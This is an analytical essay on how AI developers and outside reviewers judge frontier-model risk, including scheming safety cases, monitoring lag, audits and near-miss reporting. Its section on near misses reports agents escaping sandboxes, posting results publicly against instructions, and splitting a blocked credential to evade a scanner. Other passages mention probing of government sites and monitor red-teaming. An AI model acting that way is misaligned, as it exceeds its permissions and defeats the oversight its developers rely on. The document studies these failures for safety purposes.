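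The closest thing to this test is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low, but not quite negligible, risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It has since reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) and the sections on automated research in the February 2026 report (METR, 2026) and the August report (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

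| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view of it | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | One disagreement slightly lowered its confidence |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Several supporting claims were weak |
| May 2026 | Very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed | The report's evidence did not establish this |
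| November 2026 | Low risk of catastrophe from automated research by the models of mid-July | Agreed | The models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

METR accepted the main conclusion all four times, which is evidence that Anthropic's staff do not badly underestimate the chance of a catastrophe. But "very low" can describe a wide range of estimates. NASA's engineers and managers could both have called the shuttle's risk low while their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, and METR's and Anthropic's estimates may also differ more than their shared wording suggests.

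METR's reservations all expressed more doubt than Anthropic had. The strongest came in its May review, which found the company's staff poll inadequate. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the absence of any public reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field, suggested that the model couldn't do so. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in the poll as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

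METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence for it was too weak. Relying on such evidence is dangerous because the same poll could have kept producing reassuring results after a better model had made the conclusion false.

METR itself sometimes relies on a lack of past incidents. In March, it based part of its confidence on the weeks in which the public had used Opus 4.6 without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against frequent, obvious sabotage but weak evidence against rare or hidden sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August similarly cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones, though it lists among its limitations that models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes.

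### How fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

The clearest disagreement is over how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own work. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speedup as significant but less than twofold, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

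METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. By METR's calculation, progress on one measure that the company tracks as an early sign had sped up 1.97 times. METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

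METR also published its own estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, hiring and AI use. The main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks. METR compared the index's growth after October 2025 with its growth in the preceding year and a half.

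| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the rate of progress had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

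Understating this acceleration means underestimating what the models can do, so it is an example of the second error, underrating a system's capacity for harm, rather than the first, overrating its reliability. The practical danger is that safeguards may not be ready in time. If a company expects to need stronger safeguards in a year but its models improve twice as fast as planned, it will need them in six months.

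However, the gap was partly in what Anthropic reported. Its private estimate was close to METR's, so its staff had mostly seen what METR saw, but the public wording left out their uncertainty. Incentives could explain the omission, since announcing that a company has crossed its own warning threshold is awkward, but so could caution about claiming too much. Also, METR's estimate was for October, so it does not directly test a statement about the models of mid-July. For July, METR claimed only that a crossing was plausible.

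Anthropic soon changed its position. In early November, it said in its filing for a stock market listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the evidence showed that it already had. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

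Outsiders underestimated the acceleration of AI R&D by more than Anthropic did. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If expertise in building models had caused Anthropic to underrate its own, outsiders should have made better guesses, but theirs were worse. METR also changed its mind once it had seen the data. Access to information explains this pattern better than expertise does.

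The assessment also complicates the question of whether employees exaggerate how much AI helps them. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, Anthropic's staff said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. But Cotra argues that doubling the company's overall progress would require a much larger gain in researchers' speed. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside computing power, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labor speeds up, then:

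speedup in algorithms = √(speedup in labor), so speedup in labor = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra raises this to about 10 times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The result is near the staff's own figure, but it depends on a very simple model and on AI having caused nearly all of the acceleration. The result still weakens the case for assuming that employees' estimates are wildly inflated. In April, Redwood Research considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely if taken literally, though Anthropic's staff were then using earlier models.

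### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

METR could ask Anthropic's employees what their numbers meant, but the reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case worked mainly from a published paper. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They came from City St George's, University of London, and two AI governance groups, and had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI evaluation and governance. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft at the end.

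DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and enough awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence and then searches for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn the conclusion. They also worked out their own ways in which the model might cause harm, and built counterarguments. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the fact that people who write safety cases tend to look for support.

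Some gaps were basic. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on a deployment or whether it was only a research exercise. The wording was also inconsistent, with the models described as "almost certainly incapable" of this kind of harm in the paper's abstract but as systems that "could not" cause it in the diagram of the argument.

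The reviewers then disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Two software failures caused large losses without anyone needing to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because the Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

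The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. This was partly because the tests covered only the language model. The reviewers' sketch of a deployed system had eleven parts, including the model's memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors, any of which could affect what the system could do.

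One failure path the reviewers described doesn't require the model to scheme. A team first uses AI for low-risk work such as unit tests and documentation. When the model does well, the team gives it more freedom and checks it less, then hands it tasks that senior engineers used to do. Eventually the model writes most of the new software, and people no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice problems or step in. The reviewers called this path highly plausible without strong countermeasures, but gave only low-to-moderate plausibility to a misaligned model deliberately weakening a company's defenses.

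The reviewers' finding resembles Starbuck and Milliken's account of how success leads people to reduce safety margins. But the reviewers reached it by reasoning and by analogy with other industries, and had no data on how Google's engineers supervise Gemini. It supports the idea that overtrust could arise at an AI developer, but doesn't show that it has.

Barrett and colleagues were less confident in the argument than DeepMind was. That is weaker evidence of overconfidence at DeepMind than it seems, because they lacked DeepMind's unpublished evidence and were looking for faults. They also attributed the safety case's shortcomings to the state of the field as a whole, and praised it as unusually explicit. That explicitness gave them more to criticize than a vaguer argument would have.

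### What tests of a model miss

No test of Gemini would reveal the over-reliance path, because it concerns the people around the model. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for more dangers of this sort using methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They constructed an imaginary developer from public documents and assumed that it used a coding agent internally and already had monitoring, code review and restricted access. They asked whether people could still lose the ability to check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

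They used three methods:

- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) examines a written plan for how an organization should work, looking for missing responsibilities and feedback.
- Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who controls what, and asks how an instruction could be unsafe, for example because it comes too late.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) traces how normal variations in everyday work can combine to create a hazard even though no part has failed.

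STECA revealed about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Public documents described technical controls in some detail but often omitted who was responsible for them. For instance, they named someone who could expand a deployment but no one with the matching authority to restrict it. They also didn't identify who assesses catastrophic risk, although the law requires developers to do so.

Another weakness was that the monitoring described in the public material could lag 30 minutes behind the agent. An agent that acted every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time, so even a monitor that detected every dangerous action might flag it too late. Testing the model's behavior, or even the monitor's accuracy, would not reveal this problem.

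One hazard from the STPA analysis, a mismatch between safeguards and a model's actual abilities, bears directly on the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration. This can happen even when the safeguards have no faults, if the company underestimates the model. The FRAM analysis suggested that a mismatch could also grow gradually, as routine variations in people's work made safeguards less well calibrated and less independent of each other.

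Carlucci and colleagues caution that a responsibility missing from public documents may exist inside a company, and that other analysts using the same methods would find a somewhat different set of hazards. The study therefore identifies questions to put to a developer, but cannot show that any developer has misjudged its risks. The questions seem worth asking, because when OpenAI was handling the July 2026 outage, some staff knew about the agents' message board but the leaders managing the response did not. The study is also not fully independent of the DeepMind review, since Sean Fillingham and James Walpole worked on both.

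### How reviewers depend on the companies they review

Reviewers can compare their judgment with a developer's only if the developer lets them see its evidence, and companies set very different terms.

| Review | What the reviewers saw | The company's power over the result |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review |
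| METR on acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything not already public |
| Barrett and colleagues on DeepMind, April 2026 | Published documents | Could comment on a draft |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had no redactions by Anthropic, and METR kept its conclusions. In November the company let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could choose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual data requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely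 on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyze data. It depends more on Anthropic's permission to do such work, and an evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if nobody applies pressure. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

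There are also very few reviews, and on METR's list of publications, every review of a company's risk report concerns Anthropic. A developer that invites criticism may judge its risks better than one that doesn't, so these reviews could make the industry look better calibrated than it is.

Agreement between reviewers and developers is less reassuring if they share the same assumptions. Many people who evaluate frontier models have much the same technical training as those who build them. Suppose a developer and a reviewer each have an 80% chance of being right about whether a model is safe. If they make mistakes independently and reach the same answer, that answer is 94% likely to be right. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. METR and Anthropic are presumably somewhere in between.

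METR also read Anthropic's conclusions before giving its own, which may have made the two more similar. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers make their own assessment of matters such as how harm could occur before reading the developer's. If both sides also gave numerical estimates, it would be much easier to tell which was more confident and by how much.

Some outside reviewers look for flaws that a company can confirm for itself, which avoids the problem of unknowable risks. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list. Another METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI in October 2026 and also found weaknesses. Almost any complex system has some, so these discoveries alone don't prove that either company was overconfident.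 They would be better evidence if the engineers who built the monitors had first predicted how many weaknesses an outsider would find.

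## Safeguards on internal deployment and the evidence for them

A developer could ask its engineers to make such predictions before every outside test and then compare them with the results. This would help counter the habit of drawing confident lessons from good results. The developer would need other remedies for familiar methods that crowd out better ones, safeguards that weaken after each success, and unnoticed failures.

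Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from other fields, such as aviation, workplace safety and pollution control. The claim that the remedies would work as well at a frontier AI developer is an inference.

### What developers now require before staff use a model

Developers' rules on internal use were limited until recently. *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, records OpenAI's answer to a survey question about internal use. OpenAI said that models at or approaching its "critical" level would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no models at that level. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad use by staff rather than afterward.

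OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a stricter process in which a model moves from research to use by employees and then to release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before employees use the model more widely, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.

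Some of these tests replay records of employees' past work with OpenAI's coding agent, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI treats the start of staff use as a major change in risk because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI monitors the model at every stage, which requires about 20% more computing power during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

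OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, also calls for written safety arguments before training and argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

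An incident eight days earlier had exposed one of their limits. During a training task, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring worked as a second safeguard. 日本時事新聞 reports that it detected the activity within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, although it took two and a half hours to stop the run.

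OpenAI stopped the run and then extended the pause to all training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It had announced a two-week pause in some training in August. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge. Pauses are expensive, so they are good evidence that OpenAI will accept a cost for safety. But both pauses followed signs of trouble, so they don't show whether the company would stop when everything appeared to be going well.

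Anthropic also ended live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, after Claude had submitted forms on real websites, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Removing access eliminates that hazard and is easy to enforce. But evaluations without the web are less like the work that staff give the model, so they may miss failures that occur only on live sites.

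Google DeepMind already reviewed a safety case before releasing a model that had reached certain dangerous capability levels, and it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, criticizes a later revision of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) for its thin section on governance and its continued reliance on the company's own judgment. Meta's framework of February 2025 restricts a model at its "high" risk level to a core research team.

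### Requiring trials of outside tests

A company can counter a competency trap by requiring that part of the testing before each deployment use methods it did not develop, and that staff use those methods long enough to become good at them.

The company must also compare the methods in the right way, and Anthropic has published an unusually clear example. It aimed to build an in-house method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that would match its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run since April.

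The goal was for the in-house findings to be more substantial in total than the outsiders'. A system could meet that goal and still miss many of the flaws outsiders found. Suppose the in-house system finds 40 flaws and the outsiders find 25, with 10 found by both. The in-house system finds more, but a company that dropped the bounty would miss 15 of the 55 known flaws, or 27%.

Research on the usability of websites and software suggests that a new evaluator often finds problems that others missed. *The Evaluator Effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2001) reviewed studies in which several people assessed the same product with the same method. Average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% of the problems. Some of the problems that only one evaluator reported may have been trivial or mistaken, so a developer would have to spend time sorting real flaws from false alarms.

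Delay is probably a bigger drawback than expense. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took roughly 78 working days, spread over three months. A frontier developer can easily pay for that much work, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* notes that major model releases come about every 110 days, so a three-month review could end just as the next model arrived. Outside tests that the company can rerun on each new model would avoid this problem.

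### Writing down forecasts and scoring them

A forecast made before deployment makes it harder to learn the wrong lesson from a good result. The people who approve the deployment would write down how likely they think various failures are over the next month and how they would recognize each one. Someone else would then check what happened.

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a manager gives a 5% chance that an agent will corrupt shared data in each of 20 deployments, and it does so in 4 of them:

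average score = (4 × 0.95² + 16 × 0.05²) / 20 ≈ 0.18

A manager who had predicted 20% each time would have scored 0.16. The gap in scores looks small because corruption was uncommon either way, so the company should also compare the predicted 5% directly with the observed 20%.

Weather forecasters can become well calibrated when they get this kind of feedback. Evidence from less regular events is more modest. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues analyzed a four-year tournament in which thousands of people forecast world events. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with no training. Everyone in the tournament received scores, so the result does not isolate the effect of scoring. Zollo's bank study offers similar evidence, since confidence did less damage at banks with more written tools, but it did not examine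 forecasts.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI simulates how it will respond in realistic conversations, then compares the predicted rates of various behaviors with the rates after launch. AI Brief (2026) reports that these predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, based on about 1.3 million conversations. A behavior predicted to occur once in 1,000 conversations would typically occur about once in 670 or once in 1,500. These results measure the simulation method's accuracy, though, and nobody has published similar results for forecasts by the managers who approve internal deployments.

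Anthropic comes closer to scoring its own judgment. It publishes safety goals with a target date and a statement of confidence, and later reports whether it met them. It had "moderate confidence" in the bug bounty goal, which it completed almost three months early. That phrase could mean anything from 50% to 80%, so nobody can score it, but Anthropic could give a number instead with no extra effort.

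Severe failures are too rare for forecasts of them to be scored in any reasonable time. A developer can instead ask for forecasts of events that come before such failures, such as how many flaws an outside team will find in a sealed test environment or how long staff will take to stop an agent during a drill. These forecasts take little time, but a written estimate of a 5% chance of harm could become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives staff a reason to write lower numbers or avoid forecasting.

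### Fixing limits before the results come in

A company can resist trimming its safety margins by deciding before deployment what evidence would justify less review and what result would require more. For example, it could require people to review every change an agent makes to production code until 3,000 consecutive changes contain no serious fault. Someone outside the team would have to approve any change to this rule.

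Anthropic used limits of this kind in the spring of 2026, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments, and it required each repaired one to pass a new review before use. That figure is a useful indication of how many faults had built up during normal work.

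According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI proposes that a training run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. It also proposes that several senior managers review each safety case and that any of them be able to veto the run.

The value of several vetoes depends on how differently the managers think. Suppose each of three managers would miss half of all dangerous runs and wrongly veto 10% of safe ones. If they judge independently, only 12.5% of dangerous runs get past all three, but the managers also block 27% of safe ones. If they always make the same mistakes, half of the dangerous runs get through, as with one manager. Three people promoted for the same expertise in building AI systems may be closer to the second case.

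Aviation's large-scale experience with fixed limits is discouraging. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft isn't at the right speed, height and angle by a certain point. The Flight Safety Foundation found in 2017 that crews abandoned the landing in only about 3% of the cases where this rule applied. Nearly all the others landed safely, and probably learned from this that they could ignore the rule. Skilled people may therefore reduce a safety margin in practice without any change to the written rule.

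A limit that stops work automatically is harder to ignore, but someone can usually change or override it. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The drawback is that nobody inside the company could then quickly correct the group if it were wrong.

Competition makes every fixed limit harder to keep, because a developer that keeps to its limits may lose ground to one that doesn't. OpenAI gave this reason for proposing shared limits in November 2026. Under the proposal, each developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing a threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal specifies neither the threshold nor how to pass the check. For now, companies mostly act alone. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude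 took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed or paused some work but neither is stopping.

### Imagining that the deployment has failed

A team can set limits only for dangers it has thought of. In a "premortem", an exercise devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, people assume that a plan has already failed and write down why. This makes it easier to raise doubts, because the leader has asked for them and nobody has to predict failure. Before OpenAI's September incident, a leader might have asked staff to imagine that it was October and a model had reached the internet, and to write down how it got there.

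Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, tested the premortem with 178 people assessing a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The exercise lowered their confidence in the plan more than several alternatives did, such as listing its pros and cons. This is relevant to overtrust, but lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. The study did not measure whether the exercise led to better plans or fewer failures.

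A premortem takes only an afternoon. The main danger is that it becomes a ritual in which the same people list the same risks before every deployment. A developer could reduce this danger by inviting staff who had not worked on the model and by counting how many of the suggested failures led to a new test or a changed permission.

### Reporting near misses

A near miss is useful only if someone reports it and the right people hear about it. NASA has run a reporting system for US aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send their accounts to NASA, which removes names and cannot punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

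People have filed well over a million reports, so the arrangement clearly leads them to speak up. It is much harder to say how many accidents it has prevented, since aviation became safer for many reasons. Because the reports are voluntary, they can show that a type of hazard exists but not how common it is.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar system. EconoTimes reports that any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure and that the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This differs from the aviation system because the company receives the reports, decides what to publish and employs the people who file them. The safety policy that Anthropic (2023) introduced now comes with a ban on retaliation and a procedure for reporting breaches. Anthropic has also promised to publish accounts of its models' behavior more often, and its *Investigating unintended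 model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases that had minimal effects.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes near misses with a model built to work alone for long periods, which OpenAI first gave to a limited group of employees. Staff had told the model to post some results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model instead followed other instructions it found, spent an hour looking for a flaw in its isolated environment, and then posted the results publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a security credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

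OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed this behavior. The company paused employees' access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor.

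This response is better than only fixing the flaws the model had used, because OpenAI also tried to change the model's tendency to look for flaws. But the replay covered only known situations, so it provides little evidence about new ones. OpenAI also applied the lesson to only one deployment. When it published its account on July 20, its staff were linking the break-in at Hugging Face to agents in a separate evaluation that had no such monitor.

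Even a good detection system can fail when people dismiss its warnings. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some flagged training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The company is tightening its rules for dismissing flags. Reviewers will need more time as a result, because most systems that catch rare faults also raise many false alarms.

### How many actions to check at random

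Near-miss reports cover only the incidents that someone noticed. Random checks help find others because they include work that seemed to go well. They also reveal what the monitors overlook, which reading only flagged transcripts can't do.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful. The chance that a random action is harmless is 0.999, so the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful action is:

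1 − 0.999^n = 0.95, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

In general, the answer is about three divided by the rate of harm. It rises sharply if reviewers don't recognize harmful actions. The last column of the table shows the answer if they notice 13.6% of harmful actions, matching the share of testers who refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's study of Claude Code.

| Rate of harmful actions | Checks needed if reviewers notice every one | Checks needed if they notice 13.6% |
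|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 2,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 220,000 |

People at Anthropic read about 50 flagged transcripts a week. If they read 50 random ones instead, and 1 in 1,000 transcripts contained something harmful, they would need 60 weeks for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one, and by then the company would have replaced the model several times.

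Checks that find no harmful actions also provide only limited evidence of safety. After 3,000 such checks, a company could be fairly confident that the rate of harmful actions was below 1 in 1,000. If its agents took a million actions a day, up to 1,000 of them could still be harmful. The calculation also assumes that harmful actions occur independently. When many agents copy each other, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, harm comes in clusters, and a random sample is more likely to miss it. A developer should therefore check more often where an agent has dangerous permissions, and use random checks elsewhere to find what those checks miss.

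The best evidence that random checks change behavior comes from workplace safety. California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that could have been chosen but weren't. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. But the inspectors could impose fines and order repairs, so a reviewer who can only write a memo may have less effect.

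### Who carries out an audit and who receives it

An internal audit department checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose work it examines. Large banks and publicly traded companies usually have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes three levels at which such a department could work.

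| Level | What auditors would check | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, reliability of refusals | Quickly | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve, escalate or override a decision | Slowest | Low |

Audits of systems and governance are probably the most useful against overtrust, because they examine the people and procedures around a model. For example, an auditor could trace a sample of old alerts to see whether they reached someone with the authority to stop the work.

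The chief auditor proposes a plan and the board approves it. The board should also control the auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal, because auditors are unlikely to criticize people who control their careers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is not an independent auditor, since it takes part in decisions and leaders can override it. A board committee supervises the process, but without its own source of information it can only read what management sends it.

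Moving safety staff out of the group that builds the models does not guarantee their independence. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department. The team would no longer answer to the people who build the models, but critics fear it will lose access to the developers' work and answer to managers with other priorities. An auditor needs access to the developers and a separate reporting line to the board.

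Studies of ordinary companies provide some evidence that internal audit reduces misconduct. Ege (2015), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, found less misconduct at companies with better internal audit, after accounting for the quality of their boards and outside auditors. But this may be because well-run companies have both good auditors and honest managers. Having internal auditors report to the board also doesn't guarantee that they will prevent misconduct. Wells Fargo's internal auditors reported to its board, yet for years the bank's employees opened accounts that customers had not requested.

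External auditors work for a separate organization, but they are independent only if the company can't choose, pay or silence them in ways that reward a favorable result. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested this with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for one pollutant, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

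The researchers changed the arrangement for a random group of plants by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is unclear which mattered most, but the experiment is strong evidence that the terms of an audit affect what auditors report.

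By this standard, METR's reviews of Anthropic are only partly independent, because Anthropic controlled METR's access to company data and could redact the results. A regulator could remove much of this dependence by choosing the auditor and receiving the full report. One risk is that valuable secrets would leak, although companies could limit this risk by letting auditors read sensitive material only on secure premises.

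### Whether outsiders know enough

Developers can reasonably object that outsiders know too little to judge a frontier system. Few people outside these companies have worked with models of this size, and the models change before an outsider can learn much about them. Outside researchers have also guessed less accurately than insiders, most clearly about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

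The objection is strongest for questions about what a new model can do. It is much weaker for audits of systems and governance, which rely mainly on ordinary security and auditing skills. An auditor doesn't need to know how to train a model to discover that an alert never reached the manager who could have stopped an evaluation. Such audits call for operating expertise, and people from aviation, nuclear power or hospitals may have more of it than a model's builders do.

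How much outsiders know also depends partly on what companies let them see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* contrasts AI with nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors with access to monitoring data at each plant. The inspectors can know less about the reactor than its operators, as long as they know enough to ask for evidence and notice when an answer doesn't make sense. If an outsider gets something wrong, the company can correct it with evidence, and having to produce that evidence helps guard against overconfidence.

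This is a good argument for adding outside reviewers, but not for replacing insiders with them. A review team might include former developers for the technical questions and safety specialists from other industries for the rest. A team of only former developers would lose much of the benefit of outside review, because they may share the industry's assumptions.

### Which laws reach internal use

Several recent laws cover internal deployment to some extent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares two state laws, the European Union's rules and a federal proposal as they stood in January 2026.

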